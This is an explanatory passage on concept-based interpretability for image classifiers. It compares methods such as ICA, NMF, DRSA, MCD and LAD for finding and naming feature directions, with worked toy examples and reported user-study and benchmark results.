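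Independent component analysis (ICA) replaces the right angles with a stronger condition on the scores. Two scores are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other, which is more demanding than a correlation of zero. Suppose beds and stoves each appear in half the images, independently of each other, and each object's score is 1 when it is present and −1 when it is absent. The sum and difference of these scores are also uncorrelated, and the variance is the same in every direction, so PCA can't choose between the two pairs. But a sum of 2 implies a difference of 0, so they aren't independent, and ICA would choose the separate scores for beds and stoves.

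A common way to find independent scores is to look for directions whose scores are as far as possible from a Gaussian distribution, since mixtures of independent scores tend to be closer to it. One measure of this distance is excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of a standardised score minus 3, which is 0 for a Gaussian. In the coin example it is −2 for each original score and −1 for the sum or the difference. The method fails if the original scores are Gaussian. The sum and difference of two independent Gaussian scores with equal variances are also independent and Gaussian, so the statistics of the scores can't identify the original pair.

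### Patterns that can only add

ICE, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the features as a product SD, where neither the scores S nor the patterns D contain negative numbers. In most convolutional networks the features are non-negative because the ReLU activation function sets negative values to zero. ICE also assumes that the presence of a concept only adds to the features.

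Here M changes S to SM⁻¹ and D to MD, and both must stay non-negative. If the two patterns in D are beds and stoves, this rules out using their sum and difference instead, because the galley kitchen would then have a score of −4.

Requiring non-negative scores can still allow other mixtures. Suppose the probe dataset contains only the studio flat and the staff room, and someone adds half of the stove pattern to the bed pattern. The studio flat then consists of 4 units of the new pattern and 1 of stoves, and the staff room of 1 unit of the new pattern and 1.5 of stoves. The rebuilt features are unchanged and every score is non-negative, but the "bed" pattern now includes part of the stove pattern. Adding the hotel room to the dataset would exclude this mixture, because the hotel room's stove score would have to be −2.5.

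The same reasoning gives the general rule. Suppose every pattern has at least one image that contains only that pattern and at least one feature that only that pattern uses. Those images force M⁻¹ to be non-negative, and those features force M to be non-negative. Only tables that reorder or rescale the patterns satisfy both conditions, so an exact factorisation is unique apart from those changes.

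This may be one reason to factorise small pieces of images. ICE factorises each position in the feature maps separately, and CRAFT uses crops, which are more likely than whole photographs to show a single object. The pieces are only approximately pure, though, because each position in a late layer responds to a large part of the image.

CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization) can also split a pattern that seems to combine several things. It collects the crops that score highest on the pattern, takes their features from an earlier layer and factorises those. A pattern for a whole animal might separate into patterns for its parts. This step is meant to recover distinctions that the later layer may have merged, so it does more than choose new directions in the same subspace. However, the earlier features are not connected to class scores by a simple weighted sum, as features at the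 last layer are.

Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with PCA and k-means clustering in a study with 157 participants. In each trial, a participant saw an image with one highlighted region and chose which of five concepts matched it. Each concept was illustrated by five example images. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table combines the results for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet with Fel and colleagues' measurements of the last layer of the same type of network. Instability measures how much the directions differ when fitted to different subsets of the images, so lower is better.

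| Method | Relative error in rebuilt features | Share of scores that are zero | Instability | Correct matches by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 | 37.8% |
| k-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 | 66.3% |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 | 74.4% |

NMF also had the highest accuracy for an Inception-V3 network (62.6%, against 44.8% for k-means and 40.0% for PCA) and for a ResNet50 trained on birds (81.1%, against 78.6% for k-means and 57.0% for PCA). Its lead over PCA was statistically significant in all three settings, but its lead over k-means was significant only for Inception-V3.

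The participants did not seem to notice when they had misunderstood. For the ImageNet ResNet50, their average confidence was 77.7% with NMF and 78.3% with PCA, although they answered correctly about half as often with PCA. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to PCA, because the example images came only from the high end of each direction and participants may also need to see the low end to understand a PCA direction.

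### Few active detectors

*Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023) starts from the observation that a given position in a picture normally shows only one of "car", "plane" and "sky", so successful detectors for these concepts shouldn't all respond there. The same applies to "red" and "white". If the directions correspond to real concepts, most detectors should be off at any one position.

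Their method rotates the feature space to make this true. Each direction w has a threshold b, and its detector outputs y = σ(wᵀf − b), where σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1. The method divides the outputs at each position by their sum to form a distribution q, and minimises the entropy of q. The entropy is 0 with one active detector, 1 bit with two equally active detectors, and 2 bits with four.

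The entropy is 0 whenever only one detector has a nonzero output, even if that output is just 0.01. A second loss, −Σ q log₂ y, therefore pushes the outputs of active detectors toward 1. With one active detector, this loss is 6.6 at an output of 0.01 and 0 at an output of 1.

The directions have to be perpendicular, so that a car's features don't automatically count as red. On several common networks, Doumanoglou and colleagues found directions that scored better than the network's own features on interpretability measures based on labelled images. But the objective conflicts slightly with their own example. A patch of a red car should activate both "car" and "red", which adds 1 bit of entropy, so the loss somewhat favours a single "red car" detector.

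### Separating the evidence for a class

None of these conditions involves the classifier's output. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), which Chormai and colleagues introduced alongside PRCA, looks for directions or small subspaces that contribute to a class score in different images. As in PRCA, the relevance of subspace k for an image is (U_kᵀf)ᵀ(U_kᵀc), where c measures how the class score responds to the features. DRSA sets negative relevances to zero and combines the rest in two steps.

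1. For each subspace, it squares the relevances, averages them over the images and takes the square root. This rewards subspaces that are very relevant to some images and irrelevant to others.
2. It averages the square roots of these results over the subspaces and squares the average. This favours solutions in which every subspace has a share of the evidence.

For example, if two images have features (2, 0) and (0, 2) and c equals f, the first original axis has relevances of 4 and 0, and the second has 0 and 4. Step 1 gives √(16/2) = 2.83 for each axis, and the objective after step 2 is also 2.83. Rotating both axes by 45 degrees makes every relevance 2, which lowers the objective to 2. DRSA therefore selects the original axes, although each image's total relevance is 4 in both cases.

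Chormai and colleagues proved that DRSA becomes ICA based on kurtosis if c equals f, the scores are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, each subspace has one dimension, and step 2 uses squares instead of square roots. DRSA has no exact solution in general. The search starts from a random rotation and alternates between improving the objective and making the directions perpendicular again, so different starts may give different answers.

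To test the separation, they divided a layer's features into four subspaces and made a heatmap for each. They repeated the patch-removal test used for PRCA with all four heatmaps in parallel. A low value on this test means that the heatmaps quickly identified separate pieces of evidence.

| Division into four subspaces | VGG16, first version | VGG16, second version | NFNet-F0 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
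| Random | 4.07 | 3.47 | 3.39 | 3.23 |
| DRSA without the classifier's response (c replaced by f) | 3.20 | 2.80 | 1.96 | 2.40 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 2.53 | 1.96 | 2.16 |

Most of the improvement over random subspaces comes from the structure of the features. Accounting for the classifier's response helps further in both VGG16s but makes no difference in NFNet-F0. For the ResNet18, the gain is smaller than the error bar of up to 0.40. Each subspace in this test is large, with 128 dimensions for a layer of 512 features. The objective depends only on a subspace's total relevance, so it doesn't determine the directions inside the subspace.

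### When the true directions can be recovered

Better conditions on the directions are useful only if they lead to the right directions. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) define precisely what this means. They assume that a list of components z, such as a bird's wingspan and beak length, generates each image, and that the network's features are f = Dz for some invertible matrix D. A method identifies the components if its scores are guaranteed to equal z apart from the order and scale of the entries.

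They transferred known theorems about PCA and ICA to this setting and proved two new ones, for disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) and independent mechanism analysis (IMA).

| Method | Condition on the components | Condition on the image or the network |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | The network encodes them in perpendicular directions |
| ICA | Independent, with at most one Gaussian | Any invertible linear encoding |
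| DMA | None on their distribution | Each component affects different pixels, and the network ignores every other change to the image |
| IMA | None on their distribution | The components' effects on the pixels are perpendicular and vary in relative size between images, and the network ignores every other change |

DMA separates components by the pixels they affect. If small changes to a bird's wing alter only wing pixels, and small changes to its head alter only head pixels, then a score for the wing should respond only to wing pixels, while a score that mixes wing and head would respond to both. Each row of N holds the absolute values of one score's sensitivities to the pixels, and is scaled to length 1. DMA minimises the average of ‖NNᵀ − I‖², which is 0 when no two scores respond to the same pixel.

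IMA keeps the signs, so it allows components to affect the same pixels as long as their effects are at right angles. Because this condition is weaker, it needs the extra requirement on relative sizes. Leemann and colleagues give the example of a sky divided into left and right halves. If both halves always affect the image equally strongly, dividing the sky into upper and lower halves would satisfy the condition just as well.

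Tests on two sets of artificial pictures confirmed the theory. In one, three bars changed brightness and a fourth moved up and down, all with equally strong effects, and only DMA recovered the components perfectly. In the other, a single bar changed in colour, width and position, which affected overlapping pixels, and only IMA succeeded.

The results for a trained classifier were much less tidy. Leemann and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with six features on pictures of geometric objects. The object's colour, shape and orientation and the wall's colour determined the class. They then made floor and background colour increasingly correlated. The scores below run from 0 to 1, where 1 means that each direction predicts exactly one component and each component has exactly one direction.

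| Correlation | Network's own features | PCA | ICA | IMA | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.343 | 0.652 | 0.266 | 0.369 |
| Moderate | 0.247 | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.333 | 0.392 |
| Strong | 0.244 | 0.376 | 0.309 | 0.302 | 0.411 |
| Very strong | 0.238 | 0.238 | 0.409 | 0.295 | 0.435 |

ICA scores far higher than the other methods without correlation but loses about half of its score at moderate correlation. Its score partly recovers at the bottom of the table, probably because two almost identical components begin to act as one. DMA scores highest in all the correlated cases, though its lead over PCA at moderate correlation is within the standard errors. Even the best score, 0.652, is far below the perfect recovery that the theorem guarantees when its conditions hold.

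Correlated properties matter because they cause many of the mistakes that explanations are meant to reveal. In one of Leemann and colleagues' examples, a ResNet50 misclassified a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern. Most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds, and the network had learned to treat darkness as evidence of a jack-o'-lantern. An explanation has to separate the lantern from the darkness to expose this error, but ICA's guarantee doesn't cover two properties that usually appear together.

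DMA's guarantee covers correlated properties but requires other assumptions, which darkness violates because it changes almost every pixel in a picture, including those of the lantern. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that real images don't strictly satisfy these assumptions and that the results get worse as the violations grow. On a ResNet50 trained to recognise birds, one of DMA's 30 directions had white birds at one end and black birds at the other. Such matches with labelled attributes are encouraging, but they can't confirm that DMA identified the true components of bird photographs, because nobody knows what those are.

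### A test with known answers

In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tested the standard methods on an artificial layer whose true dimensions they had chosen. The term "tuning dimension" comes from neuroscience and means a property of the input that accounts for much of the variation in a group of neurons' responses.

The layer consisted of 28 Gabor filters, small striped patterns that fade towards their borders. Each responds to stripes or edges in part of an image. The filters differed only in frequency (the spacing of the stripes), angle and phase (where the light and dark stripes fall). Many image classifiers have similar filters in their first layer.

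Dey and colleagues recorded the layer's responses and fitted each method with three and then six components. For each component, they chose 32 points from its lowest to its highest observed value and generated an image to match each point. They then judged by eye which property changed along the series.

ICA recovered frequency, angle and phase. PCA recovered frequency and phase but missed angle, and NMF recovered none of the three, with either number of components. Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA failed on angle because its components have to be perpendicular, and that NMF failed because its scores can't be negative.

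They repeated the comparison on the first two layers of InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet, where earlier research had suggested seven dimensions, including several colour contrasts. With 16 components, ICA found all seven in both layers. PCA found five in the first layer and six in the second.

NMF's failure here is compatible with its success with Zhang and colleagues' participants, because the tasks differ. Phase varies between two opposites, light beside dark and dark beside light, and neither is the absence of the other. An object part in a late layer is present to some degree or absent, which suits NMF's scores because they start at zero. The Gabor result is therefore poor evidence against NMF at the layer before the head. The test was also small, and the people who judged the images knew which properties to look for, a risk of bias that Dey and colleagues acknowledge.

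The latest version of the paper has a different emphasis and a new title, *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2025). It compares principal components with single neurons in AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, 42 principal components account for 80% of the variance, but it takes 2,782 neurons to account for as much. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components reduced accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons.

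In a study with 22 participants, Dey and colleagues showed two series of images for each principal component or neuron, one in the correct order and one shuffled, and asked which changed coherently. On average, participants did better with principal components than with neurons in every layer. This supports replacing neurons with combinations of them, but it doesn't show that PCA's combinations are the best ones.

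### Concepts with several dimensions

A single direction may not be enough to represent a concept. Vielhaben and colleagues define a concept as a subspace with as many dimensions as it needs, and their method, multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), finds several such subspaces. It uses sparse subspace clustering, which writes each feature vector as a combination of as few others as possible. Vectors that can be written in terms of one another probably lie in the same subspace, so MCD clusters them together. PCA then gives a basis for each cluster, and a rule of thumb sets the number of dimensions.

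MCD adds one more subspace, at right angles to all the concepts, to hold whatever they leave out. It then splits an image's features into one part for each subspace, f = f₁ + f₂ + …. For a class with weight vector w and constant b, the class score splits in the same way:

wᵀf + b = wᵀf₁ + wᵀf₂ + … + b.

For image 1 of the toy network, with features (5, 10, 2), suppose the first concept is the plane of features 1 and 2, and the second is the line through (0, 1, 1). The only possible split is (5, 8, 0) + (0, 2, 2). With the "bedroom" weights (1, 1, 0), the two parts contribute 13 + 2 = 15, and with the "kitchen" weights (0, 1, 2), they contribute 8 + 6 = 14. Applying the same weights to the feature vector at each position before pooling gives a heatmap for each concept.

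Changing the directions within the plane doesn't change these contributions, so MCD removes the ambiguity about directions inside a concept. How to divide the subspace into concepts is still ambiguous. If the second concept were the line through (0, 0, 1), the split would be (5, 10, 0) + (0, 0, 2), and the contributions to "kitchen" would be 10 and 4 instead of 8 and 6. Both pairs add up to the class score, so we can't use this completeness to tell which division is right.

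The split is also unique only if no concept subspace overlaps the span of all the others except at the origin. Vielhaben and colleagues assume a weaker condition, that no two concept subspaces overlap except at the origin. For example, the three lines from the origin through (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) satisfy their condition, but the vector (1, 1) can be split into (1, 0) + (0, 1) or assigned entirely to the third line.

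A concept with several dimensions is harder to interpret from images. MCD projects the feature vector at each position in an image onto the concept's subspace, then ranks images by their longest projection. In the plane above, (8, 0, 0) and (0, 8, 0) have the same length, so images with nothing visible in common could both rank at the top.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, developed a related approach called block-sparse featurizers. These methods group directions into blocks and allow only a few blocks to be active for each input. The directions in each block form a basis for one multi-dimensional feature. In Goodfire's experiments, the block structure mattered more than how a method imposed it.

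### Reading a concept and writing it

A direction can supply the weights for measuring how much of a concept an image contains, or it can describe how the features change when the concept appears. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) calls the first a decoding direction and the second an encoding direction. The two generally differ because the decoding direction's measurement must also be unaffected by anything else in the image.

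Suppose a layer has two features, and each unit of "bed" adds (1, 0) to them while each unit of bright light adds (1, 1). A dim hotel room with 3 units of bed and 1 of light has the features (4, 1). A bright corridor with 5 units of light and no bed has (5, 5). Measuring beds with the encoding direction (1, 0) gives the hotel room a score of 4 and the corridor a score of 5, so the corridor appears to contain more bed. The decoding direction has to be perpendicular to (1, 1) and give one unit of bed a score of 1. The solution is (1, −1), which gives the correct scores of 3 and 0.

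The encoding direction is the right one for predicting how a concept affects the classifier. If a class has the weights (1, 3), an extra unit of bed raises its score by 1. Moving the features along the decoding direction (1, −1) would lower the score by 2, wrongly suggesting that beds are evidence against the class.

Explaining a particular image requires both directions. In the hotel room image, beds contribute 3 points (3 units at 1 point each) and light contributes 4 points (1 unit at 4 points), for a total class score of 7. Doumanoglou and colleagues do the same kind of calculation at each position in the image to map each concept's contribution.

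Methods that report a single direction per concept differ in whether that direction encodes or decodes the concept. In *ELUDE*, the rows of U are decoding directions, because they produce the scores that rank the images. The patterns in D that NMF finds are encoding directions, because adding them together rebuilds the features. In PCA, the same directions can both encode and decode, because they are perpendicular and have length 1. When the directions aren't perpendicular, changing one concept's encoding direction can change the decoding directions needed for all the others.

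If the amount of a concept is z = wᵀf, where w is its decoding direction, a standard formula estimates the encoding direction as

s = cov(f, z) / var(z).

The formula is correct if the concept varies independently of everything else in the features. Suppose instead that rooms with beds tend to be brighter, and the covariance between bed and light is half the variance of bed. The estimate for bed then becomes (1, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 1) = (1.5, 0.5), which wrongly includes part of the effect of light.

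Doumanoglou and colleagues learn both directions together. They still want few detectors to be active at each position but no longer require the decoding directions to be perpendicular. To favour concepts that influence the network's predictions, they add a loss that aligns uncertainty in the detectors with uncertainty in those predictions. On artificial data the method recovered the true pairs, and on real networks it often scored substantially better than PCA and NMF on measures of interpretability. Those measures compare detectors with labelled concepts, so a useful direction that nobody has labelled doesn't improve the score.

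## Reading a direction from the images that activate it most

Researchers name most directions by looking at the images with extreme scores, which is how *ELUDE* identified castles and golf courses. Naming has the fewest safeguards of any part of a subspace explanation, because a wrong name doesn't change any class score and so doesn't lower any measure of fidelity.

### From scores to a name

The full procedure has five steps.

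1. Compute the direction's score for every probe image.
2. Sort the images by score. Take the top few, often nine, and also the bottom few if scores can be negative.
3. Find the part of each picture that produced the score. One way is to map the direction's score at each position before pooling. Another is to cut the picture into crops and score each crop.
4. Propose a name that fits the top images but not the rest.
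5. Use the name to predict the scores of new images, and check the predictions.

Step 3 matters because whole photographs have many things in common. If the nine images that activate a direction most are all bedrooms, the direction could be responding to beds, lamps or carpets. A map that highlights the lamp in all nine narrows the possibilities.

The bottom images in step 2 add information that the top images don't give. Dey and colleagues read the two ends of a PCA or ICA direction as opposite concepts, but the opposite of a visual property is often hard to guess. In *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024), 48 participants saw six top-scoring crops for a direction found by k-means clustering. They then had to pick another top-scoring crop and the lowest-scoring crop from nine others. They couldn't easily infer the lowest-scoring crop from the top-scoring ones.

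Step 4 is subjective and open to confirmation bias, so Dey and colleagues published their readings for others to check. Step 5 addresses this problem, but many studies skip it. One way to do it is to generate pictures, as Ji and colleagues did with beards and curly coats. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes a similar cycle for neurons in the visual system of monkeys, in which AI models propose descriptions that are then checked against a simulated copy of the neuron.

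### What the top images leave out

Suppose a direction's score for an image is the amount of warm light in it, from 0 to 10, plus 3 if there is a chandelier. The table lists ten invented images.

| Image | Warm light | Chandelier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballroom | 9 | yes | 12 |
| Hotel lobby | 8 | yes | 11 |
| Opera foyer | 7 | yes | 10 |
| Sauna | 9 | no | 9 |
| Log cabin | 8 | no | 8 |
| Pub | 7 | no | 7 |
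| Bakery | 6 | no | 6 |
| Museum hall | 2 | yes | 5 |
| Office | 2 | no | 2 |
| Hospital corridor | 1 | no | 1 |

If the classifier treats any score above 5.5 as evidence for a class, the name "warm light" predicts its behaviour correctly for all ten images, while "chandelier" does so for only five. "Chandelier" seems a natural name because the top three images all contain one, but only one of the five images with scores from 5 to 9 does, and it scores lowest of the five.

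When several properties add to a score, the images that have all of them rank highest. Nine images are only 0.2% of the test images in *ELUDE*, whereas label agreement depends on all 3,947, so a name taken from the top nine may describe very little of what the direction contributes to the explanation.

### The objection from random directions

A more basic doubt comes from a 2013 paper discussed in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014). The researchers ranked images by how strongly they activated single units in a network's last feature layer, and then by how strongly they activated random combinations of those units. By eye, the top images for a random combination looked just as coherent as those for a single unit. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the space of features as a whole, not in the individual units.

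The objection applies equally to learned directions. If a random direction also yields nine pictures with an obvious theme, finding a theme is no evidence that a method has found a direction the classifier uses.

Clustered features are one reason random directions can look meaningful. Suppose bedrooms have features near (6, 1), kitchens near (1, 6) and streets near (1, 1). The arbitrary direction (0.8, 0.6) gives them scores of about 5.4, 4.4 and 1.4. If images of the same type differ by no more than 0.3, the top images are all bedrooms, although kitchens score nearly as high. Because the features are clustered, almost any other direction would also have a single type of scene at the top, and the choice of direction only determines which type.

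One of the first replies, recorded in the 2014 notes, was that single units might be more "prototypical" than random combinations. Later work gave a reason to expect this. The ReLU function acts on each neuron separately, so it treats the neurons' axes differently from other directions. For example, it turns both (3, −2) and (3, −5) into (3, 0), so only the first neuron is active for either input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) makes this argument but adds that a network could still represent a property as a combination of neurons. *Network Dissection*'s rotation test also favoured neurons over random directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes another response to the sceptics: researchers studied a few neurons in extreme detail to establish beyond doubt what those neurons detect.

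This evidence supports interpreting neurons, but a learned direction needs its own comparison with random ones. For example, in language models, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) scored the singular vectors of a model's weight matrices for interpretability. Most scored no higher than those of random matrices, but a minority scored much higher. One of the two scoring methods gave higher scores than the other even on random matrices, so without that baseline its advantage would have looked far larger than it was.

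### A similarity index for top images

Judging coherence by eye doesn't scale to thousands of directions. Klindt and colleagues, in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, replaced the eye with a formula. For a direction u with top images x₁ to x_M, the index is

II(u) = (1/M) × Σ_j Σ_k sim(x_j, x_k), with M = 5,

where both sums run over the top images and sim measures how alike two pictures are. One version of sim compares average colours. Another, LPIPS, compares the pictures' features in a separate trained network. The third is 1 if the pictures have the same label and 0 otherwise. With this last version, five pictures of dogs give an index of 25/5 = 5, and five pictures with different labels give 1, because each picture still matches itself. Three dogs, a cat and a truck give (9 + 1 + 1)/5 = 2.2.

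Klindt and colleagues checked LPIPS against human judgment by using it to simulate a test in which people had chosen which of two new images would activate a neuron more. The simulated choices matched the human ones moderately well in the early layers of a ResNet50, with an area under the curve of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The match was worse in later layers, so they ran their main experiments on an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on small images from ten classes. Their finding that k-means directions beat neurons is therefore weak evidence about the layer before the head, where most subspace explanations are applied.

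Three of their other experiments are relevant to the random-direction objection. In the first, they moved step by step from one cluster centre to another, and the index fell sharply in between. This shows that not every point in feature space is equally meaningful. But they used the images nearest to each point instead of those with the highest scores along a direction. A point between two clusters will have a mixed set of neighbours, so the experiment doesn't settle what the index would be for random directions.

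The second comparison is closer to the original dispute. They added the standardised activations of every pair of neurons in a layer and compared the sum's index with that of the better neuron. Most sums had a lower index, so mixing neurons arbitrarily usually makes it worse, but a good fraction had a higher index, which supports looking for combinations.

The third result supports the sceptics, because clusters had more coherent top images than neurons even in a network with random, untrained weights. Training changed the kind of coherence, as colour predicted activations best before training and labels predicted them better afterwards. Some of the coherence in a set of top images therefore comes from the images and the network's architecture, not from what the classifier learned, so an untrained network is a useful second baseline. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) includes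 one in an experiment where participants see 24 images from one end of a channel and choose which of two other sets comes from the same end.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses two scores. "Clarity" measures how easily a common theme emerges from the example images, and "polysemanticity" measures whether they contain several distinct themes. Like the similarity index, both scores describe only the selected images, so the three chandelier pictures would score high on clarity and low on polysemanticity.

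### Can people predict the scores?

A stricter test is whether example images help people to predict what the network does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the usefulness of an explanation as

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people could predict which images activate feature maps in InceptionV1. Participants saw two sets of reference images, one that activated a map most strongly and one that activated it least, on opposite sides of the screen. They then chose which of two new photographs they thought would activate the map more. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images that an algorithm had optimised to activate the map.

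In the first experiment, ten participants were 92% accurate with photographs and 82% accurate with synthetic pictures. Without reference images, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 participants found no significant difference between experts and lay people. With only one top image as a reference, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and 65% for synthetic pictures. Showing nine images instead of one tended to help, as did showing images from both ends of the activation range.

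These figures are close to an upper limit, because Borowski and colleagues also took the new photographs from the two extremes. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task with 767 units from nine networks and more than 1,900 participants. Accuracy with photographs was about 80% for every network, and neither larger networks nor more training data improved it.

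They then made the task harder for two of the networks by taking the new photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activations instead of the very top, while keeping the reference images the same. Even at the 99th percentile, accuracy with photographs dropped steeply, and accuracy with synthetic pictures fell almost to chance. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes were not reliably easy to predict at these lower percentiles. The distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no sign that the very top images formed a separate group. The chandelier problem therefore occurs in real networks, even among images that score higher than 99% of the collection.

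Those experiments tested single units. Learned directions may reduce the problem, but they don't remove it. Klindt and colleagues' simulated observers predicted k-means directions better than neurons at every level of difficulty, though their accuracy fell for both as the images became less extreme.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the two-choice task. They replaced the top reference images with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about a unit, and left the bottom images in place. Participants still did better than the 50% expected from guessing, because they could rule out the photograph that resembled the bottom images. They were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer (a network built on attention instead of convolution). Relative to these baselines, the ResNet50's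 83% in the earlier study is a gain of 23 points and the transformer's 80% is a gain of about 26, which puts the transformer ahead.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two open tasks. In one, participants clicked on the place in a new picture where they expected the direction to respond. In the other, they described the direction in their own words. The study had 377 participants and tested sparse-autoencoder directions in six vision transformers. Scores on the clicking task ranged from 71 to 86 across the networks, where chance is 50. Directions that responded to small, confined regions were easier to understand, but comparing only six networks can do no more than suggest such a link.

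Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood a direction. They felt most certain about the directions of a network called DINOv2, which ranked last in the clicking task and in agreement between people's descriptions. The same happened with PCA in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Step 5 is therefore still necessary when a reader feels they have understood a direction.

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the same group, found that testing only single neurons can hide differences between convolutional networks, because some networks mix more properties in each neuron than others.

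Predicting a score is also easier than predicting a label, which depends on many scores. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked people to predict a scene classifier's output. Participants were right 60.0% of the time when they saw example images and 64.8% when they saw an explanation built on eight labelled concepts. The spread was more than 20 points in both cases, so neither format had a clear advantage.

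### Changing the images changes the name

A direction's top images can only come from the probe dataset. Suppose a direction detects something that appears in one photograph in 5,000. A random collection of 4,000 photographs has a 45% chance of not containing it, and it would take about 45,000 photographs to fill the top nine places with examples of it. With a smaller collection, the direction appears to detect whatever most resembles it.

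To measure the effect on neurons, Ramaswamy and colleagues used *Network Dissection* to label 123 neurons of one ResNet18 twice, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal. 60 neurons received very different labels. For example, neuron 239 was labeled "pool table" with one dataset and "horse" with the other, and neuron 257 was labeled "tent" and "bus". When they checked how well each neuron matched its label from the other dataset, the score was usually too low to count as a match, which suggests that most of these neurons don't respond to both things.

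Someone who wants a direction to look harmless can manipulate which images activate it most. Removing nine images from a probe set of 3,947 can replace the entire set of top images while changing label agreement by at most about 0.2 percentage points. Someone could also rotate the directions within the subspace until suitable images rank highest, without changing any class score.

A person who controls the classifier has a third option, which is to retrain it so that chosen images score highest on a direction. In the toy network, feature 2 never affects the class probabilities. Image 2 has features (5, 0, 2) and scores 3 on direction *a*, while image 1 scores 11. If retraining changed image 2's features to (5, 20, 2), its score on *a* would rise to 19. The class scores would rise from 5 and 4 to 25 and 24, so the gap between them and the probabilities would stay the same. Doing this for nine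 chosen images would put them at the top of *a* without changing any prediction.

The trick works because *a* includes a feature that does not affect the head's decision. It would fail for the direction (1, 0, −2), the difference between the two classes' weights, because moving an image along that direction always changes its class probabilities. This is a reason to prefer directions that the head uses. Zimmermann and colleagues cite work showing that synthetic pictures, like photographs, can mislead.

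### Naming first: Language-Anchored Decomposition

The methods described so far find a direction and then look for a name for it. Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), by Akash and colleagues, starts with a name and then finds a direction for it. LAD explains one class at a time.

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, proposes 25 visual concepts of two or three words each, such as "pointy ears" for cats. Filters remove generic words, the class name and near-duplicates.
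2. CLIP locates each concept. LAD draws a small red circle at one position of a grid on the picture and measures how well the marked picture matches the phrase "a photo of pointy ears". Repeating this across the grid gives a map.
3. The maps for all images form the table of scores, S. LAD holds S fixed and looks for the directions D that minimise ½‖A − SD‖², where A holds the classifier's features at each position and no entry of D may be negative.
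4. For a new image, LAD holds D fixed and works out non-negative scores from the classifier's features. CLIP plays no part in this step.

Ordinary NMF learns S, but here S is fixed, so the search in step 3 can't get stuck in a solution that is worse than the best one. Fitting a class takes 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.5 for CRAFT and 2.6 for FACE. Preparing the names and maps adds about 20 seconds, once per class.

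Suppose there are only two positions and one feature, which is 10 at a cat's ear and 0 at its muzzle. CLIP's values for "pointy ears" are 0.30 at the ear and 0.25 at the muzzle, and its values for "whiskers" are the reverse. Reproducing the feature exactly would take weights of 109 for "pointy ears" and −91 for "whiskers". Negative weights aren't allowed, so the best fit is 19.7 for "pointy ears" and 0 for "whiskers". When LAD then recomputes the scores from the feature, "pointy ears" gets 0.51 at the ear and 0 at the muzzle.

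The classifier's feature has eliminated "whiskers" and turned a faint difference between CLIP's values into a sharp map. Akash and colleagues report both effects in real networks and take them as evidence that the classifier, not CLIP, determines which concepts survive. But the classifier can only select from the names supplied. If the feature responded to a collar tag hanging near the ear, LAD would still label it "pointy ears", because LAD has no category for "something else".

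The table compares LAD with three methods that don't use names. Higher is better for both scores.

| Images and network | Score | LAD | FACE | CRAFT | ICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet34 | Insertion | 0.973 | 0.952 | 0.918 | 0.907 |
| | Deletion | 0.902 | 0.939 | 0.808 | 0.545 |
| Places365, ResNet50 | Insertion | 0.972 | 0.925 | 0.868 | 0.887 |
| | Deletion | 0.880 | 0.919 | 0.828 | 0.631 |
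| Retinal photographs, DenseNet-121 | Insertion | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| | Deletion | 0.954 | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.455 |
| Skin lesions, ConvNeXt-Small | Insertion | 0.980 | 0.790 | 0.940 | – |
| | Deletion | 0.418 | 0.254 | 0.366 | – |

LAD also kept the classifier's label for almost every image. It had the best insertion scores on ordinary photographs, while FACE had the best deletion scores. On four other ImageNet networks, LAD led on deletion for two and FACE for the other two. LAD led by the most on the small MobileNetV3 (0.946 to 0.781) and trailed by the most on a ResNeXt-50 (0.867 to 0.961).

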